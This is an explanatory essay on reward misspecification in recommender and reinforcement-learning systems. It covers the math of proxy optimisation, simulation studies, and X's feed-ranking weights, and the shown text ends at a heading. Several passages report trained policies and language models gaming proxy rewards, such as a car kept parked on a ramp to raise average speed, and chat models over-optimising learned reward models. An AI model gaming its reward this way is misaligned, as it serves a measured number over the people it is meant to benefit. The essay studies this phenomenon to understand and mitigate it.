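# Reward misspecification in deployed systems and the social harms it causes

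## Reward functions and what it means to get one wrong

Many automated systems, such as video feeds, driving software and chat assistants, choose their actions to maximize a number called the reward. The rule that computes this number is the reward function, also called the objective. Reward misspecification is a mismatch between this rule and the interests by which people judge the system. In a deployed system, such a mismatch can harm people even when the data are accurate and the code has no bugs.

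*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a hypothetical video app. A video starts when the user opens the app, and the next one starts when the user swipes or the video ends. The app's *action* is choosing the next video. The app bases this choice on the *state*, a summary of the past that is enough to predict what happens next. In this example, the app builds the state from the videos the user has watched and skipped. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action given the state.

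A programmer could write the policy by hand, for example by having the app show recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. But the user may get bored, and the app will never show her new topics she would like. In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer instead supplies a reward, such as minutes watched, and an algorithm finds the policy by trial and error. It shows videos, records the minutes watched, and shifts the policy towards choices that brought more of them. Some trials must be exploration, such as showing an unfamiliar topic, and the rest exploit what has worked before.

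How should the minutes add up over time? Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest cumulative reward,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t} r_t, \qquad r_t = r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $r_t$ the reward that follows. $H$ is the *horizon*, the last step that counts. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is above 0 and at most 1, shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones; this is *discounting*. Where outcomes are uncertain, the algorithm maximises the expected value of the sum.

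Changing $H$ or $\gamma$ can change which item scores higher, even when the definition of $r$ stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app can show a lurid clip, which holds the user for 10 minutes before she leaves for good, or the first part of a series, which holds her for 6 minutes now and 6 at each of the next two steps. With $H = 0$, the clip scores higher, 10 to 6. With $H = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the series does, since 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26. If $\gamma$ falls to 0.3, the series scores only 8.34 and the clip is ahead again. None of these scores measures whether she was glad to have watched. A long horizon favours a good series, but it equally favours anything that makes the app hard to put down.

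### Ranking systems that only predict

In 2022 Gilbert and colleagues wrote that YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and Snapchat matched content to users mainly by supervised learning, in which a model learns from past records to predict something, such as whether a user will like a post. In RL terms, supervised learning is the special case where the reward is accuracy and the horizon is a single step. But to rank posts, someone also has to decide how to use the predictions, and that decision introduces a reward beyond accuracy.

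Facebook's News Feed shows how. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, both of them Facebook researchers, explain that separate models predict events such as a click or a comment. A "value model" of weights and rules then combines the predictions into one score per post. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) gives the same arrangement for Instagram and Facebook as a linear formula, in effect

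$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot P(\text{click}) + w_2 \cdot P(\text{comment}) + \dots$$

Letham and Bakshy write that the weights and rules "constitute the policy for the system". Engineers choose them by running several settings on live traffic and keeping the one that does best, for instance on a measure of "meaningful interactions", subject to limits on other outcomes. One such experiment covered 64 settings of nine parameters. The researchers also replayed old sessions in a simulator. The simulated results correlated with the live ones but became less accurate the further a setting was from the status quo, so simulation could not replace tests on real users.

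In the video app, by comparison, the weights are the policy, the metric used to choose which weights to keep is the reward, and the engineers do the work of the learning algorithm. Gilbert and colleagues call this "human-driven RL". What such a system recommends depends on its reward as well as the accuracy of its predictions. In their paper on Reward Reports, Gilbert and colleagues note that software using identical traffic models will recommend different routes depending on whether it optimises arrival time or fuel.

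YouTube has since moved to the explicit version. According to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, an RL model now ranks the videos on YouTube's watch page. The state is the user together with the candidate videos, the action is their order, and the reward is a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what the company wants) that engineers construct from behaviour within a session. Around this sits a second optimisation:

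$$\Phi^{*} = \arg\max_{\Phi} \mathcal{M}\big(\theta^{*}(\Phi)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the configuration, which includes the definition of the reward, $\theta^{*}(\Phi)$ is the model that results from training under it, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of "north star" business metrics that the company measures on live traffic. The company therefore trains the model on one reward and chooses that reward by its effect on these metrics, which act as a second reward. Wang and colleagues concede that improving the first does not guarantee improving the second, since a model can get better at a badly defined reward while users become less satisfied. They estimate that around a hundred signals and combinations of signals could go into the reward, including watch time, survey responses and retention.

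Human researchers used to do this outer search. Google's Gemini language models now do part of it, including rewriting the reward formula, and one such rewrite raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. These are the company's own results. Wang and colleagues do not name the metric, so outsiders cannot tell what went up. The result also may not be typical of the field. *AutoRSE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model agents on recommendation tasks, found that the agents' improvements came mostly from engineering refinements and rarely from changes to the core algorithm.

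### Wrong by whose standard?

Whether viewing time is the wrong reward depends on whose interests it is supposed to serve. We can judge it against the designer's goal, the user's interests, or the interests of third parties.

A video company that wants an audience for its advertisements might reward its recommendation policy for viewing time. The policy could then learn to recommend eight-hour recordings of rain, which play all night to people who are asleep. Viewing time rises, but the sleeping viewers see no advertisements. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high reward through behaviour that its designer did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. The video company is losing money, so it has a strong reason to fix the reward.

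Now suppose the users are awake. The app keeps one of them watching until two in the morning, the advertisements sell, and the company gets what it wanted. Nothing has gone wrong by the designer's standard, but something has by the user's if she would rather have slept. Gilbert and colleagues say much the same of Twitter, whose users presumably do not come to maximise their time on the site. This kind of misspecification is harder to fix because the people who could correct the reward benefit from it.

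The company and the user may both be content while someone else is harmed. Suppose a user enjoys a video that spreads a false rumour about a shopkeeper, and the shopkeeper, who has never opened the app, loses customers. Economists call such a harm an *externality*, and here the reward does not count the shopkeeper's interests. Amodei and colleagues describe the same problem as negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way, because doing so does not reduce its reward. They add that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding externalities, since there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

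Calling a reward misspecified is therefore not very informative without specifying for whom. The same problem limits some technical remedies. Inverse reward design, for example, tries to infer what designers really want from the imperfect reward they wrote down. Even a perfect version would give the company in the two-in-the-morning case the app it already has. Gilbert and colleagues grant that the method addresses some concerns, but they point out that social settings contain competing interests, which someone has to reconcile on more than technical grounds.

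*Data bias* is a different fault. It is error in what a system learns because its data are unrepresentative or mismeasured, or because past discrimination shaped them. If the app's records came almost entirely from teenagers, it would predict pensioners' viewing badly, and better records would help; they would do nothing for the woman who is still up at two, whose viewing the app predicted perfectly. Amodei and colleagues draw the line in the same place: a wrong objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". (Whether this makes the harms a separate category is a matter of dispute.)

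### Three kinds of feedback

A reward operates within a loop in which the system acts, the world responds, and the response affects what the system does next. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, using a thermostat as an example.

An ordinary thermostat uses *control feedback*. It repeatedly reads the temperature and switches the furnace on or off, following a rule the engineer set. A smart thermostat also uses *behavioural feedback*, revising the rule based on a record of how well it has held the target temperature. For example, it may learn to turn the furnace on sooner or to heat more aggressively in winter. This trial-and-error learning distinguishes RL from classical control engineering.

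*Exogenous feedback* is change in the world that the device causes but its specification does not model. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) also uses the thermostat to illustrate this. The people in the house change how they dress, and other appliances draw more power because the rooms are warmer. Some of these changes then alter the temperature that the thermostat reads, which creates a second feedback loop, slower than the thermostat's own control loop. With enough smart thermostats, the electrical load of a whole town can shift.

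All three kinds of feedback occur in the video app. A swipe changes the next video (control), a month of viewing records changes the policy (behavioural), and people who make videos notice what the app promotes and turn to outrage or conspiracy (exogenous). Exogenous feedback matters most for the choice of reward. A reward function can score only what its designer specified, and designers can hardly list the harms of exogenous feedback in advance, because it is by definition difficult to predict. The harms are therefore left out, and the reward does not penalise the optimiser for causing them. For this reason, Lambert and colleagues recommend recording how the system and its surroundings change after release.

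Prediction systems have the same problems if their owners retrain them on new data. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of predictive policing, which starts with biased data. The software sends more patrols to districts with more recorded arrests, those patrols can record more arrests there, and the racial bias in the original data grows.

### Where the idea comes from

Complaints about misspecified rewards are older than the technology. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay on organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained loudly when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when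 they were overpaid, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company also hoped for performance but got attendance, because it gave outstanding workers a 5% rise and nearly everyone else 4%, and cancelled the whole rise after three absences in six months.

Some of Kerr's cases are less clear. He reports that psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, earned $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and that 570 of 598 proceedings in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The difference in fees may have influenced the findings, but he gives no rate for a county with equal fees, and perhaps most of the people who reached a hearing really were incapacitated.

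His diagnosis has lasted better. He blames a fascination with simple, quantifiable criteria and too much weight on behaviour that is easy to see, which is more or less how viewing time becomes a reward. He also blames hypocrisy, because sometimes the rewarder is getting just what he wanted, whatever he says in public. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. An outsider therefore cannot infer from a bad outcome that the reward was a mistake.

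According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when someone collected the data. Gilbert and colleagues give an example from video recommendation. A celebrity's face in the preview image may at first predict clicks well, but once a recommender acts on that, the makers of poor videos put celebrities in their preview images too, and the correlation weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which optimising a useful metric can reach a point where further optimisation achieves nothing or does damage.

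AI safety researchers began studying the problem seriously around 2016. Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives have general causes, such as Goodhart's law, and are not just mistakes by individual designers. They were not very worried about the systems then in use. They wrote that the owner of an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop would lose some revenue until somebody replaced it. This example again judges the error from the designer's point of view, since it counts the owner's loss and leaves out the people who saw the advertisements.

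In a 2022 Berkeley white paper, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert argue that the main risks of reinforcement learning (RL) come from the initial specification of the task, whereas those of standard machine learning come from its outputs, such as unfair decisions. They conclude that choosing a reward "often amounts to a decision of public policy" and that outsiders should be able to examine the choice before deployment, and they propose a running document called a Reward Report for this purpose. Their appendix extends the argument to any machine-learning system that people deploy and keep updating, which makes the contrast with RL less sharp. Their evidence of actual harm is weaker than their argument. For YouTube and Facebook, they rely on journalism and other researchers' studies, and they leave open whether political instability comes from the mere presence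 of conspiracy videos or from a company's decision to optimise the wrong metric.

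## How optimising an incomplete reward lowers welfare

Optimising a reward that leaves out something people value can still benefit them for a while. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use a mathematical model to work out when it starts to harm them. In the model, a human represents any designer, and a robot represents any system that optimises on her behalf.

The state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The human's utility $U(s)$, a measure of how good the state is for her, rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are feasible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take. Because the human cannot write down everything she cares about, she gives the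 robot a proxy utility $\tilde U$ that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, staying within the feasible states, to make $\tilde U$ as high as possible.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender whose designers value advertising revenue ($A$), the quality of engagement ($B$), the diversity of content ($C$) and the well-being of the community ($D$). Utility is the sum $A + B + C + D$. They model the limits on users' attention and screen space as $A^2 + B^2 + C^2 + D^2 \le 100$. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers settle for the proxy $A + B$.

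Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), roughly what a chronological feed with plenty of diversity might look like. Suppose also that the optimiser raises $A$ and $B$ together and takes equally from $C$ and $D$. The feed then passes through these states:

| $A$ and $B$ (each) | $C$ and $D$ (each) | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
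| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises all the way down the table, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below where it began. This happens because raising $A$ lowers $C$ by more and more as $A$ grows. At the start, a small increase in $A$ reduces $C$ by only about 0.3 times as much. When both are 5, it reduces $C$ by the same amount, and when $A$ is 7 and $C$ is 1, by seven times as much. The proxy counts the gain in $A$ but not the loss of $C$. Most of the damage comes late, with utility dropping by 3.4 over the last 0.6 points of proxy gain. A team that watched only the proxy would see steady improvement with diminishing returns, and might well optimise harder.

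Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the outcome for every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen, and in each case the feed eventually ends up worse than it started.

### Why the loss can be unlimited

Theorem 1 concerns where the neglected attributes end up. Let $\tilde U$ be any continuous proxy that strictly increases in the $J$ attributes it names. If the robot's path settles at some state $s^*$, then

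$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every attribute } k \text{ that the proxy leaves out.}$$

To prove this, suppose the path settled at a state where some unmentioned attribute $k$ was still above its floor. Lowering $k$ slightly would free some of the resource, because $C$ rises with every attribute, and the freed resource could be used to slightly raise an attribute that the proxy names. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the robot had not finished. It can finish only when every unmentioned attribute is at its floor, as attributes $C$ and $D$ are in the last row of the table.

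Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is comfortable. Theorem 2 therefore deals with how bad things get. Its condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, anyone who moves far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if the following is true: for every $u$, every proxy of the kind just described, and every attribute $k$ that it omits, there is a threshold $B$ such that, if $b_k < B$, full optimisation of the proxy drives true utility to $u$ or below. (Where the proxy has no maximum and the path keeps moving, utility may bounce back, but it keeps returning to $u$ or below.)

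The proof uses the same trade. Compactness guarantees that, among all the states with utility of at least $u$, there is one with the highest proxy score. If the floor leaves room to lower $k$ from there, lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a named attribute raises the proxy score further. The new state scores higher than every state with utility of at least $u$, so the robot's best state must have utility below $u$.

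This proviso is why "arbitrarily low" utility needs a low enough floor. The feed example doesn't illustrate this, because its loss stops at 14.1. (Squares also grow again below zero, so the feed fits the model's assumptions only while its attributes are not negative.) In a smaller invented case that does, utility is $A + C$, the constraint is $e^A + e^C \le 2$, the proxy is $A$, and both attributes start at 0. Each fall in $C$ lets $A$ rise slightly, but never above about 0.69. If the floor for $C$ is −1, utility ends at about −0.5. If the floor is −1,000, utility ends near −999, though the proxy gains less than 0.7.

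How low the floors are in real life is an empirical question. A feed with no diversity might only be dull, but a community's trust or a person's health can fall a long way. The theorem also describes what happens if optimisation runs to the end, and does not predict when welfare starts to fall. We would need evidence from real feeds to tell whether any of them has passed that point.

### Changing the proxy along the way

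For each attribute, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a *sensitivity*,

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility that one more unit of resource would buy if it went into attribute $i$. In the feed it equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start this is 0.25 for $A$ and $B$ but only 0.07 for $C$ and $D$, so $A + B$ was a good proxy on the first day. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point the designers are paying for revenue with things they now value more, and the proxy that once helped them has become the wrong one, although nobody has edited it.

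The human could therefore keep checking the state and rewriting the proxy so that it always names the most sensitive attributes. Theorem 3 shows that such a proxy raises true utility as long as the world stays close to the state for which the human chose it. This guarantee holds only if the robot is *efficient*, meaning it never reduces an unmentioned attribute without using the freed resources to increase a named one. Without this assumption, the robot might destroy a great deal of $D$ for a tiny gain in $A$, and switching it off immediately gives the best guaranteed result. The robot must also change the state slowly relative to how often the human updates the proxy.

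A second remedy is to forbid the robot to change the unmentioned attributes. In the feed this is safe but useless, because with $C$ and $D$ frozen at 6.78 the resource is already fully used and $A + B$ cannot rise above 4. In theory, combining the two remedies works better, because the process converges on the best feasible state if the human repeatedly names the most and the least sensitive attributes and freezes the others.

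To update the proxy in time, somebody must notice that well-being has become scarce, but the designers left well-being out because they could hardly measure it. A rough periodic check, such as a survey, may be enough where continuous measurement is not possible. The mathematics gives a reason to revise rewards, but separate evidence is needed to show that the practical methods work.

### Three kinds of error, tested in simulation

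In that model, the proxy is wrong because it leaves something out. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort the possible errors into three kinds and illustrate them with road traffic. *Misweighting* means measuring the right things but giving them the wrong relative importance. For example, a city may want short commutes and gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions, but give acceleration too little weight. A wrong *ontology* means using a different quantity to stand for the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A wrong *scope* means measuring over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, it may push congestion into local streets.

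The researchers then built nine faulty proxies in four simulators: a highway with a few automated cars among human drivers, a city choosing its COVID restrictions, a device dosing insulin for a patient with Type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on each proxy and scored them on a "true" reward that they had also written. To see what happens as systems become more capable, they varied the size of the neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude.

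In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored better on the proxy and worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline was sudden. In the clearest example, cars merge onto a highway from a ramp and the proxy is average speed. Small networks let the automated car merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Above a certain size, the policy keeps the car parked on the ramp. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but average commuting time gets much worse because the people on the ramp never arrive. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a *phase transition*, and it worries them because the earlier trend gives no warning of it.

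They also varied capability in other ways. In the traffic task, letting the policy choose its acceleration more finely left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. More virus testing, which gives the COVID policy better information, had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training on a proxy that underweights smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

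Four of the nine proxies did no harm as the networks grew. These included three of the four misweightings, whereas three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error did damage. Getting the proportions slightly wrong may be less harmful than measuring the wrong thing, but nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish that. One harmless proxy rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. More capable agents survived longer and collected points along the way, so the game score also rose.

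Pan and colleagues found that nearly all the harmful proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, often strongly. The only negative correlation was for average speed at the merge. They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far each policy's actions departed from those of a trusted policy. One such detector scored 88.9% at a highway bottleneck but 45.2% on the COVID task, below the 50% expected from guessing.

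These results are from 2022 and used networks that were tiny by present standards; one of the trusted traffic policies had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as developers scaled up their models. However, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) summarises experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which language models trained against a learned reward first improved and then got worse, though the effect was milder when the reward model was larger or had more training data. A stronger optimiser finds more of the gaps in a reward, but improving the reward leaves fewer gaps to find, so whether reward hacking gets worse depends on how developers divide their effort between the two.

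Karwowski and colleagues also estimated how often the true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, paired random true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them, and increased the optimisation step by step. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true reward ended below its earlier peak. The pattern can therefore occur without a contrived example, but because the environments and rewards were random, the figure does not estimate how often it occurs in deployed systems.

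Their explanation represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and increasing a reward means moving in a particular direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to follow it in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which can lower the true reward. The faces force trade-offs, as the resource limit did in the feed.

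### When a proxy stays harmless

The strictest standard of safety is that improving the proxy can never make things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the total rewards a policy can expect under each. If there is no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*.

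Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, meaning that no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more to the owner than any single room it rewards.

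This reassurance no longer holds once the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic nine times out of ten and another always cleans the kitchen. The proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, gives them 0.9 and 0, but they are worth 0.9 and 1 to the owner. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows more generally that if the available policies include all the random mixtures, or even a small continuous region of them, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. But with a finite list of policies, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Restricting what a system can do may therefore be a better way to make it safe than perfecting its reward.

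Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because a proxy reward counts as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even two that would never come up in training. They stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward, with some $r > 0$, over the situations that arise under a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the base policy. By this definition, the feed is not reward hacking at (5, 5, 5, 5), or at any point before utility falls back below 17.6. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated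 Proxies* (2026) both use this definition.

It comes with a guarantee. Measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, and write $\chi^2$ for a measure of how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the usual ones. Then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the square root is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With $\chi^2 = 4$, the square root is 1.2, and the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain. A correlated proxy is safe when the policy stays near familiar behaviour, but a policy that parks on a ramp indefinitely is far from how human drivers behave.

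Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from a base policy in three of Pan and colleagues' environments. In the traffic simulator, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), and unrestrained optimisation of the proxy lowered it to −57.38. When the researchers penalised departures from the base policy's usual states and actions, the true reward was −1.15, close to the −0.93 they got by training on the true reward. In the insulin simulator, limiting changes in single actions was not enough. A policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step still took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the small differences added up.

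The guarantee depends on an estimate of $r$, which requires some knowledge of the true reward. It also ensures only that the result is no worse than the base policy, which is little help if the base policy is a feed that already harms people. Karwowski and colleagues' remedy also requires some knowledge of the true reward. They stop training early, at a point that depends on an upper bound for the angle between the proxy and true reward. This prevented every decline in their experiments but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, and its guarantee no longer holds if the bound is wrong.

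Other work studies the distribution of the proxy's errors, treating the proxy as true value plus error. A high score usually indicates real quality if large errors are very rare (a *light tail*), but the highest scores are mostly error if huge errors are less rare (a *heavy tail*). *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls Goodhart's law *benign* when the true goal has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful, *weak* when further optimisation becomes useless, and *strong* when further optimisation does harm.

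*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to chat models. Developers usually train these models against a learned reward and penalise them for drifting from their earlier behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, this penalty can fail completely. A policy can then reach any average reward without being more useful, by very rarely producing an output whose score is far too high, which adds little to the measured drift. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty lets quality rise without limit.

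The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. The assumption that a proxy's error is independent of true quality is more doubtful. In one of their counterexamples, the proxy is accurate for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. As selection gets stricter, it picks out middling answers that scored well by chance, and quality stops improving. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, and their emphasis is different. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when quality and error are both light-tailed, but they construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which over-optimisation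 occurs. It seems too early to tell developers that light tails are enough to prevent over-optimisation.

### Whose utility?

All these results compare a proxy with a single true reward. They assume that this reward exists and stays fixed while the system runs, and that only one optimiser acts at a time. But users' tastes change, sometimes because of the system, and companies optimise against each other. The most consequential assumption is that everyone agrees on what the true reward is.

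In the insulin simulator, whether a policy counts as reward hacking can depend on which objective researchers treat as the true reward. Pan and colleagues used the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy. Their larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, even after counting the emergency visits avoided. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure from the point of view of a patient who struggles to pay. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles, with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritises saving money on insulin. Both choices are defensible, and a policy that one group would call a success could count as reward hacking for the other. The same difficulty arises in the COVID results, where the larger network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions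 low by acting early. It counts as misaligned only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restrictions imposed before illness is visible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave the combining of several people's preferences to future work, but the omission matters in their feed example. The sum $A + B + C + D$ is hardly any real person's utility, since few users care about advertising revenue. Suppose the company cares only about $A + B$ and the users only about $C + D$. The company then gains at every step, but the users lose from the first, even while the total rises from 17.6 to 20. A designer who updated the proxy exactly as the theory recommends would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5), after the users had lost about a quarter of their initial utility.

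## Feeds ranked by predicted engagement

The feed in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is scored on advertising revenue and the quality of engagement. Real feeds rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning behaviour that is easier to record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published parts of its ranking code since 2023 and outside researchers have run experiments on its feed.

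### From a pool of posts to a ranked list

In August 2026 X published much more of the code behind For You, its default feed, including the weights on different signals. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the company withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, because spammers could use them to evade those rules.

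JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post, walks through the code in detail. Its author read the code with the help of AI, so some particulars may be wrong, but X's own documentation from early 2026 describes the same core. When a user opens the app, the system goes through five steps:

1. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and a retrieval model picks others from the rest of the platform.
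2. A neural network makes about sixty predictions for each post, such as the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the total. A post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75% of its score, for example, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%.
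5. It sorts the posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The spare ones fill the gaps when later checks remove a post.

The third step is the reward:

$$\text{score}(u, p) = \sum_{a} w_a \cdot P(a \mid u, p),$$

where $P(a \mid u, p)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ takes action $a$ on post $p$, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. (For a quantity such as viewing time, the predicted number of seconds takes the place of the probability.) As in Facebook's value model, the company sets the weights itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that the weights were not even in the code that Twitter released in March 2023. The company changes them so often that it stores them separately, and it had to publish them separately too.

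### Two posts under two sets of weights

*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, an article from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that the first weights Twitter published made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets. Twitter soon replaced these weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, which halved the weight of a reply relative to a retweet.

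That change alone can reorder a feed. Suppose the two candidates are a post mocking a political party and a photo of a friend's puppy, and the model makes the following invented predictions for one user.

| | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score with reply = 27 | Score with reply = 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe | 5% | 2% | 2% | 0.585 | 0.315 |
| Puppy | 40% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.435 | 0.368 |

Under the first set of weights, the jibe post scores 0.025 for likes, 0.02 for retweets and 0.54 for replies, so it ranks above the puppy post. The second set of weights reverses the order. The predictions are the same in both cases and may be perfectly accurate.

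The order flips when the weight of a reply passes 17. Twitter could not work out which side of 17 to choose by collecting more data on who replies to what, because the choice depends on how much a reply is worth, and to whom. A company that sells advertisements next to long arguments might reasonably choose 27, while the user might prefer to see the puppy first. By August 2026, on JOPR's reading, X had cut the weight of a reply to 5, but set it at 20 for original posts where the user and the author follow each other.

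The other weights in the 2023 list also reward activity. Social Media Today lists weights of 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engages with, 12 for opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a tweet, and 10 for opening a conversation and staying at least two minutes. But Twitter subtracted points for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested in this tweet". Narayanan welcomed this because it gave users some way to teach the system what they did not want.

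The formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action, so rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the ranking. X's weight for a report is −234, and JOPR gives 0.5 for a like. If the predicted chance that the viewer will report a post is 1 in 10,000, the post loses 0.023 points, less than half of what it gains from a 10% chance that she will like it. Some people concluded from the weights that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received.

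The ratios between weights also matter more than their size, since doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking. Mick, a private user of X who tracks the releases, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 points in August 2026 to 55.72 in a later version. Mick also gives the weight of a like in the later version as 0.708. If a like weighed 0.5 in August, as JOPR reports, then the penalty shrank relative to a like, from about 86 likes to about 79.

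### What Facebook and YouTube chose to count

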